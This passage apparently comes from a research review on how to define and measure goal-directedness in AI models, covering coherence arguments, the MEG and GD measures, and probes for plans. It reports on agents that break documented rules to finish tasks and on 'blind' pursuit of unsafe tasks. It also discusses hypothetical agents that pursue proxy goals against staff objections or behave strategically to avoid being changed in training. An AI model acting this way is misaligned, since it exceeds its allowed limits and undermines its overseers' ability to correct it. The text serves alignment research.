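All these cases describe models with one well-defined goal. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness and distinguishes it from a "messy" kind. Some discussions assume that a model has a general ability to achieve goals and stores its current goal separately, so that changing the goal redirects all of that ability. Carlsmith doubts that people work like this. A model could instead have a mix of habits and competing impulses that together earn high reward. Such a model might have no definite preference about whether to pursue coins for ten minutes or for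 ever, at least until something makes it choose.

### Why coherence is not enough

Some writers have tried to argue more directly from skill to goals by appealing to consistency. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered.

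A highly capable agent would presumably avoid such waste. According to coherence arguments, it does best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximising its expected utility, the average of those values weighted by each outcome's probability. This may seem to imply that any highly capable agent must have a goal.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, an example that Grace also discusses. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define:

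U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every moment, and no other behaviour could score higher. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a thermostat or a memorised route. If all we know about a system is that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything it will do.

Soares's argument survives this objection, because it concerns systems that reach an outcome despite obstacles, and the twitching robot doesn't. But the objection shows that an observer needs more than a fit with past behaviour to attribute a goal to a model. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, suggests that a goal should let us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Shah compares two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks up each position in a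 huge table of moves. They make the same moves until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first player is still perfect, but the second now loses to almost anybody.

Someone could still argue that the second player's goal is to follow its table. Shah wants to exclude such goals, but admits having no theoretical way to separate them from real ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* cites a literature review by Adam Shimi that also lists a restricted range of goals as one mark of goal-directed behaviour.

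Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling the pursuit of a goal. A robot that only twitches does not meet this criterion, because a program can predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the world and then picked its action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. But a chess program is far easier to predict by assuming that it will try to win than by working through its code by hand.

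Shah answered that many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by treating it as having goals, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good reason not to rely on what a particular observer finds convenient. It is a weaker objection to the shortest-program criterion, which depends on the choice of programming language but not on the observer's knowledge. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) later quantified a related idea about prediction.

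Grace defends a weaker link between coherence and goals. Consistency may make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, if the gym assistant has an internal preference for saving its user money, it or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and afterwards it will work more steadily towards that goal.

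Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and Grace notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument applies most clearly to systems that already have something like preferences. It may explain how a confused set of goals becomes more orderly, but not how a model gets its first goal.

### What to expect in a new environment

Suppose a company uses rewards to train an agent to cut spending on software. The company then lends the agent to a hospital, where it is prompted to shorten the waiting lists.

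If Christiano's picture of a prompted model is right, the agent will work on the waiting lists as persistently as it once worked on savings, spend money where that helps, and change direction again with the next prompt. Anything that carried over would probably be an interest in reward or in something that had reliably accompanied it. Soares also expects persistence, but thinks the agent's target is very unlikely to be exactly what the trainers intended. He thinks it would more probably be a mix of things that accompanied success in training, and that the agent might keep pursuing them when the hospital's staff objected.

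Ngo and colleagues' argument allows for two different results. If the agent learned to follow instructions in general, it will behave as Christiano's picture predicts, because obeying each new prompt is a broadly scoped goal. If it learned to save money, it may close an evening clinic that was keeping waiting lists short. Researchers can tell which goal it learned by giving it an instruction that conflicts with saving money, or by giving it no instruction and seeing whether it cuts costs anyway. They would also have to check that it understands how a hospital works, since it might close the clinic by mistake.

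Testing Carlsmith's distinction requires another choice, between a small saving today and a much larger one after the agent's run has ended. An agent that wants savings only within the episode will take the small one. An agent with a beyond-episode goal will wait for the larger one, unless it suspects it is still in training and that waiting would lead its trainers to change it.

Because of Shah's objection, observers in all these tests have to name the goal before the agent arrives at the hospital. A utility function built afterwards from the agent's record would fit whatever it did there, whereas a prediction such as "it will save money" could turn out to be false on the first day.

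## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

If an observer predicts that an agent will save money, the prediction may be right, wrong or partly right. Several research groups have tried to quantify how accurate such predictions are, and most of them build on Dennett's intentional stance.

### Agent or device?

An early attempt compared two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, called a system a device if a rule linking inputs to outputs explains it best, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They called it an agent if the best explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

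P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The agent term on the right averages over every goal on a list, and the device term averages over a large family of reactive rules. The averaging matters because a large enough family contains a rule that fits almost any path. The family's total probability is spread over many possible paths, so the path the system actually took receives little of it.

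The researchers tried this on a triangle they moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.

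In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. The device explanation fitted this path better when the researchers assumed a single goal for the whole run, but the agent explanation fitted much better once they allowed for an occasional change of goal. An observer who assumes one goal per run could therefore miss goal pursuit in a language model agent that receives new instructions halfway through.

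The method only compares two explanations, so it can give one a high probability even when both predict poorly. After the triangle made 100 random moves, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The total prediction error (the sum of −ln p over the moves, where p is the probability given to the move that occurred) was 141.6 for the device explanation and 144.1 for the agent explanation. Giving each of the four possible moves a probability of one quarter would have produced a lower error of 138.6.

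### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer predicts an agent's actions by assuming the agent has a particular goal than by treating every action as equally likely. For example, we can calculate MEG for a mouse that walks towards cheese 80% of the time, when the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right.

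The first step is to write the goal as a utility function U. Here the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

An observer who knows only the goal doesn't know how good the mouse is at reaching it, so the next step is to find the most random policy for each level of expected utility that any policy could attain. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is zero when an action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Many policies would give the mouse an expected utility of 0.6. It could always find the cheese on the left and find it 60% of the time on the right, which has an average entropy of 0.34. Or it could go towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, which has an entropy of 0.50, the highest possible at that level of expected utility. The first policy favours the left, which the goal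 gives no reason to expect. Choosing the most random policy keeps such assumptions out of the prediction.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

m(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σₐ′ exp(β E[U | a′, s])

Here m(a | s) is the predicted probability of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β sets how reliably the predicted agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. For the mouse, β = ln 2 gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese.

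The last step scores these predictions against what the agent does and keeps the best score:

MEG_U(π) = maxₘ E_π[Σₜ (ln m(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ))]

The agent's policy is π, and nₜ is the number of actions available at step t. The expectation is over the agent's actual behaviour. In tasks with many steps, the calculation of m must also account for later utility, but varying β still covers every level of success.

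The policy that best predicts our mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has an average log probability of ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

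In general, MEG lies between 0 and Σₜ ln nₜ. An agent that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and one that always takes the uniquely best action scores the maximum. An agent that always takes the uniquely worst action also scores the maximum, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can instead give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance.

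MEG's upper limit grows with the number of decisions. For ten moves with four options each, it is 10 ln 4, or about 13.9. This makes sense if MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, since a longer task can provide more evidence. But a score of 2 on that task would be weak, even though it is far above the most our mouse could score in one move.

Rescaling the utility function does not change MEG, but it would change the result if an observer fixed β at 1. The prediction for the perfect mouse would then have an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at the cheese only because the observer had changed the units.

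### Why the cheese has to move

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right always reaches it, and its MEG for the goal of getting cheese is 0.69. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the same mouse reaches it half the time. If we predict that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability q, the average log probability of this prediction is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½. This prediction is the same as a uniform guess, so the mouse's MEG is 0.

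The mouse follows the same policy in both environments, but getting cheese and going right require different behaviour in only one of them. The table compares this mouse with one that always goes to the cheese.

| Mouse | Candidate goal | MEG, cheese always on the right | MEG, cheese on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes to the cheese | Be on the right | 0.69 | 0 |
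| Always goes right | Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | Be on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first environment, every combination gets the maximum score, and more data from that environment would not help. A little variation doesn't help much either. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the mouse that always goes right still scores 0.37 for getting cheese. Researchers faced the same problem with agents trained in CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always had the coin at the far end.

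MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations an agent actually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

### Choosing which goals to compare

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For example, a program that recommends videos might be shifting its users' tastes in some unknown direction. The observer can still use MEG by listing possible utility functions, calculating MEG for each and taking the highest value. A neural network can replace the list and represent a huge range of utility functions, but the search may then miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound.

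If the list of utility functions includes ones defined on the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, just as Shah's twitching robot maximised a utility function that rewarded twitching. MEG avoids this if the observer considers only the effects of actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

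If an agent takes instructions, the observer has to include them when defining the goals to test for. Suppose we tell a robot to go left in half of its runs and right in the other half, and it always obeys. Its MEG is 0 for the goals of being on the left and being on the right, but 0.69 for the goal of being wherever the instruction specifies. An observer who ignored a language model's prompts could similarly conclude that a very obedient model had no goals.

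The choice of goal also affected the results of an experiment in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As MacDermott and colleagues made the agent's policy more random, its MEG fell towards zero, both for the intended goal and for the best-fitting goal they could find. They then tested an agent that acted perfectly as they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Its MEG for the intended goal fell, because more policies could now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. Its MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its route better.

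This result helps answer Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about ever finer descriptions of a goal, such as whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. In CliffWorld, the measure favoured a narrower description over a broader one because the two predicted different moves. Two descriptions that predict the same moves in every situation tested get the same score, and the observer needs another test to choose between them.

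Goals in the distant future raise a similar difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. For example, if an agent is working towards an outcome next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's state, it will pursue tomorrow's state at least as strongly. Observers therefore don't have to wait indefinitely for evidence of a long-term goal. But an agent can also strongly pursue tomorrow's state while being indifferent to next week's outcome, so such pursuit can't show that it has what Carlsmith calls a beyond-episode goal.

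MEG is also hard to calculate. An observer has to be able to run other policies in the environment, and can't work from a record of the agent's behaviour alone. The published experiments used only small grids, and the calculation may need too much computing power in complex environments.

### Goals out of reach and other agents

Suppose the mouse's grid contains no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. MEG is 0 in this case, which MacDermott and colleagues consider a strength because an agent shouldn't count as pursuing something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no behaviour could score above 0 here, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

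Both sides are right if we treat the score as evidence. A mouse in an empty grid gives an observer no evidence about whether it wants cheese, and neither does a stone that can't move. A score of zero is misleading only if someone takes it as proof that the goal is absent, which MacDermott and colleagues warn against. Testing the mouse in a grid that contains cheese could provide the missing evidence.

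MEG is harder to apply when agents reason about each other, because it assumes a causal model without cycles. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may be reasoning about the other's reasoning. Game theory offers methods of searching for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its strategy alone, but the computation required can grow exponentially.

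Their conclusion that mutual influence makes goal-directedness impractical to measure is too strong for tests in which the experimenter controls the other agents. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, it is part of the first mouse's environment, and an observer can calculate MEG for the first mouse without finding an equilibrium. The objection is stronger outside the laboratory, where agents adapt to one another and nobody can fix the others' policies.

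### Separating the goal from ability

Two mice that each reach the cheese 60% of the time both have a MEG of 0.02, because the calculation uses only their behaviour. This is true even if one mouse has a poor sense of smell and is doing its best, while the other could find the cheese every time but usually doesn't bother to sniff.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes ability into account. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure, GD, compares three levels of performance:

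GD = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average score on the task, and "random" is the average score of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. "Full use of ability" is the best average score an agent with the same relevant abilities could get.

A mouse that moves at random reaches the cheese 50% of the time. The mouse with the poor nose and the careless mouse both reach it 60% of the time. The mouse with the poor nose can't do any better, so its GD is (60 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 1. The careless mouse could reach 100%, so its GD is (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.2. An agent that does as well as it can therefore has a GD of 1, even if it often fails. A negative value means the agent does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the experimenter has underestimated its abilities.

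Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this approach could in theory help with the stone and similar cases. For the stone, all three levels of performance are the same, so GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is arguably better than MEG's 0, since it can't be mistaken for a finding that the stone has no goal.

GD is difficult to measure because it requires a separate measurement of ability. An experimenter could test the mice's sense of smell by rewarding them each time they identify the correct side, but the careless mouse may be careless in that test too. If it identified the correct side only 70% of the time, we would calculate its GD as (60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.5 and greatly overestimate its goal-directedness.

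### Building towers

To test language models, Everitt and colleagues built a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could write out its reasoning and then choose an action, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, but averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 cm. The researchers told the model in the instructions that repeated measurements would help and that it could take as many as it wanted.

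There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks to find out which are tallest.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out such a division and build it, although 20% of actions change at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
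- **Combined task:** do all of this without being given the heights.

The researchers tested each model on smaller tasks, including estimating the height of one block, listing possible arrangements, calculating the heights of towers, picking the best arrangement and building a specified one. They used the results to simulate what the model could achieve on the main tasks. For information gathering, they added a randomly drawn error to each block's true height, using the errors the model had made when height estimation was its only task. They then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the true height of that tower. The average over 10,000 simulations was the performance expected if the model fully used its ability. The baseline came from randomly chosen pairs of blocks.

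They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, repeating each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of a GD of 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the shortfall was within the margin of error.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them several times. Although it had the ability to do so, it took no more measurements and built a poor pair of towers.

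Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash got very high goal-directedness (GD) scores on the plan-and-execute task, even though they didn't complete it perfectly, because they built towers as well there as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o got lower GD scores because they were almost perfect at building in isolation but did no better than other models on the full task. Ranking the models by skill would therefore have produced a different order from ranking them by GD.

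The length of the text that models had to read can't explain most of their shortfall, although it may do so for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some settings. The researchers tested this by guiding the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the same work themselves.

The researchers also tested whether prompts could change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash tried on information gathering. They told it to "really go for it", or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first prompt improved its performance and the second reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed far below what its measured ability would have allowed. One sentence in a prompt is a weak intervention, so this doesn't show that training couldn't close the gap.

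Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, on a test in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that GD reflects a stable trait of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before treating it as an established property.

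A low GD also doesn't show what a model was doing instead. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring after one try may be serving that goal well. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully models pursued the goal in the prompt. GD doesn't measure goals that a model carries from one setting to another, though such a goal might lower the model's GD.

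### Do newer models still hold back?

The eight models are now far behind the best systems. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Later studies of newer models didn't calculate GD, but some compared the same kind of work in smaller and larger jobs.

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks, from logistics to finance. They made the tasks longer by adding activities that depended on one another. The models met an average of 90.4% of the individual goals on the shortest tasks and 46.8% on the longest. They sometimes submitted a final answer after meeting less than a quarter of the goals, with more than half of their allowed tool calls left. These cases made up 2.4% of failed final answers on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the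 longest.

As in the block-building result, but on a larger scale, models seem to have stopped while they could still have done more. The study doesn't establish how much they could have achieved by continuing, and some of those that stopped early may have been stuck. Some runs had already met a failure by the time they had used as many calls as a reference solution. Over the rest of their allowance, goal completion in these runs rose from 61.0% to 88.6% on the shortest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the longest.

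A model can do less work without pursuing its goal less strongly. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro the same tasks either separately or in one continuous session of up to 40 tasks. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less in the continuous sessions. On one set of tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the models ran short of space in their context windows. Yet the average success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their rates when the tasks were given separately. They were reusing what they had learned, for example by not re-examining files they already knew.

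DeepSeek v4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 points when it did tasks in one continuous session instead of separately. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, it succeeded 70.1% of the time when it did them separately. If we take that as its ability and assume that random actions never succeed, a drop of about six points gives a GD of roughly 0.9. This comparison is rough because a continuous session also changes the tasks. The model has to decide which of its old notes and scripts to trust, and an earlier mistake can spoil a later task. Still, the comparison shows why an observer should look at effort and results together, since a model that takes fewer measurements can still build the best tower.

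Persistence is also a poor substitute for goal-directedness, because sticking with a smaller goal can get in the way of a larger one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tests goal commitment by letting players stay with their current goal or switch to a better offer. GPT-5 switched less readily than the human players and completed slightly fewer goals, an average of 36.7 compared with 38.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched more readily than the humans and completed 39.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30.

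More persistence can also do harm. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied long tasks that agents could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Persistence, the tendency to keep working until the task is finished, raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate fell back to roughly its original level only when a user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. This effect is much larger than the encouraging prompt's effect on block-building in 2025, but the two studies measured different things, since an agent can break a rule to finish a job without using more of its ability.

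*Just Do It!?* (2025) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for a similar tendency in agents that operate computers to pursue a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. The models tested showed it in 80.8% of cases on average. The study scored what a model set out to do separately from what it completed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed blind goal-directedness in 84.4% of cases but completed the undesirable action in only 21.1%, so its limited ability made it look safer than its choices suggested. A model can have both high blind goal-directedness and low GD, since an agent may rush ahead with a task and still do it carelessly.

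### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows an agent's goal exactly and has watched it act perfectly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because that also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the observer can infer.

They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient. A helps two of them and B helps three, so the AI chooses B. Hospitals now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that raises their blood pressure. In training, only two of the five types had high blood pressure. A helped one of these types and B helped both.

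The observer cannot tell from the AI's past choices what it believes would happen to the other three types if their blood pressure were high. The AI might believe that B would help two of them and A none, in which case it expects B to help four of the five types and A only one, and it will choose B. Or it might believe that A would help all three and B none, in which case it expects A to help four of the five and B only two, and it will choose A. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen.

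The observer can do better if the new situation was common in training. Let p be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and let g be B's advantage over A in those cases. In the simplest version of the problem, the smallest advantage that the AI could believe B to have in the new setting is:

pg − (1 − p)

The first term comes from cases like those the AI has met. The second covers all other cases and is based on the worst possibility, that A would always help and B never would. If the result is above zero, the observer can be sure the AI won't choose A. In the example, p is 2/5 and g is 1/2, so the result is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and the observer can't rule out either treatment. If four fifths of the training cases had involved high blood pressure, with the same g, the result would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could rule out A.

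Bellot and colleagues proved that watching an agent in several environments can narrow down what it might believe. This fits with Richens and Everitt's theorem about altered environments. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any choice it might make.

These results assume that the AI correctly understands the effects of its actions in training and always does what it expects to work best. Real models don't meet either condition exactly. Bellot and colleagues show that when the assumptions are relaxed slightly, the predictions become less precise but are still useful. For example, if the AI's beliefs about its training environment could be slightly wrong, the worst case drops from −0.4 to about −0.55.

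They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a proxy, such as its own idea of health instead of the test result that its trainers recorded. If the proxy nearly always agrees with the test result in training, an observer can still rule out some of what the AI might do elsewhere. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two are related, no record of past behaviour rules anything out. Learning more then requires testing the AI in situations where the proxy and the intended goal favour different actions, or finding evidence of its goals and beliefs inside the network.

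## Do models represent goals and plans internally?

A network might contain a map, a plan or a lasting goal, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. A map is information about the present situation, such as where the cheese is. A plan is information about actions the agent has yet to take. A lasting goal would be a part of the network that steers it towards the same kind of outcome across different settings. A mouse could know where the cheese is without planning a route to it. It could also plan routes to any target an experimenter chose without having a lasting goal of its own.

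### Reading a network and changing it

As a neural network works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from them. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, each possible answer k has its own list of weights, wₖ. Given the activations g, the probe calculates a score for each answer and picks the highest:

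scoreₖ = wₖ · g

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a probe can predict from a simulated mouse's activations which side the cheese is on, even in new mazes, those activations contain information about the cheese's location.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the mouse uses the information. A mouse that always goes right may still encode where the cheese is, and a probe could read this just as well. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers often train a second probe on the agent's raw input and check that the second probe does much worse.

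Intervening on the activations is a stronger test. For example, researchers can add wₖ to g so that the probe reads "cheese on the left" when the cheese is on the right. If the mouse then turns left, the information helps determine where it goes.

Probes and interventions can give very different results. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studied a network trained on a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One probe predicted which way the player would next leave each square, with an F1 score of 72% (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). But editing the activations so that this probe predicted a different direction changed the player's move to match in only 7% of cases. A probe for the direction in which boxes would move scored 86%, and edits based on it worked in 49% of cases. The box movements probably determine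 most of the player's path, so a probe can predict that path from activations that do little to control it.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in their maze study of GPT-OSS-20B, because behaviour alone may not be enough to tell a wrong goal from a mistaken belief.

They used square grids 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from an open room to a maze with no loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

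Arghal and colleagues next mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder. Across 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance. They conclude that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. But the comparison could miss some biases. A model that favoured moving right would do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, so if the direction from start to goal was already random in the original grids, its average performance would stay the same.

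The model could use keys to reach a goal, but it also collected keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It could therefore pursue an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards a further goal. In similar mazes without the door, however, it still made a detour to collect the useless key in 17% of runs. The researchers also built mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. The prompt may also have contributed, since the instructions for these mazes explained how to use keys and doors.

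To look for a map, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of one square to identify whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map of the maze. When the probe was a small neural network, it identified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe identified 39.1% correctly on those grids.

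The neural-network probe found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled nearby squares as the goal. Its best single estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably. The activations therefore seem to contain an approximate map, with more detail about the things that matter most for the task.

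Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its later predictions couldn't depend on earlier ones. Its accuracy on the next move was 41.5% using activations recorded before the written reasoning and 66.5% using activations recorded after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Meanwhile, accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

The probe also predicted longer plans better from activations before reasoning than from later ones. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases using the earlier activations. Reasoning seems to have replaced a broad representation of the maze and the route with a decision about the next step. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that knew only the first move could also do much better than chance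 by repeating it.

### Does the model act on its map?

Arghal and colleagues also found that, of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% would have been right if the map they decoded had been accurate. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

This is a reasonable reading, but some of the agreement must be coincidence. If the goal is up and to the right in a fairly open grid, both "up" and "right" are good moves, so even a randomly misplaced goal would make many wrong moves look right. The decoded map also matched the model's behaviour less well overall than the real maze did. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right according to the decoded map, compared with 86.9% in the real maze. The researchers attributed this to reducing a blurred map to one position each for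 the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

They then intervened on the smallest grids, copying activations into the original run from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had decoded the map. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but only when done at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the text of a grid is not very different from showing it another grid. These experiments therefore don't establish that the decoded map steers the model, and the researchers leave that question open.

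### Plans that researchers can change

The Sokoban network provides much stronger evidence of a plan. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the consequences of its moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count such a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square, the side from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When they drew the probes' readouts as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes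 from boxes to targets.

These routes changed as the network worked. In some levels it began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five steps before moving, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as these routes became readable.

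For the intervention, the researchers designed levels that the network could solve by a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size did this about 30% of the time. Rerouting a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

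Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same type of network on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The player sometimes walked in circles near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared, so most of the circling probably gave the network time to improve its plan before it touched a box.

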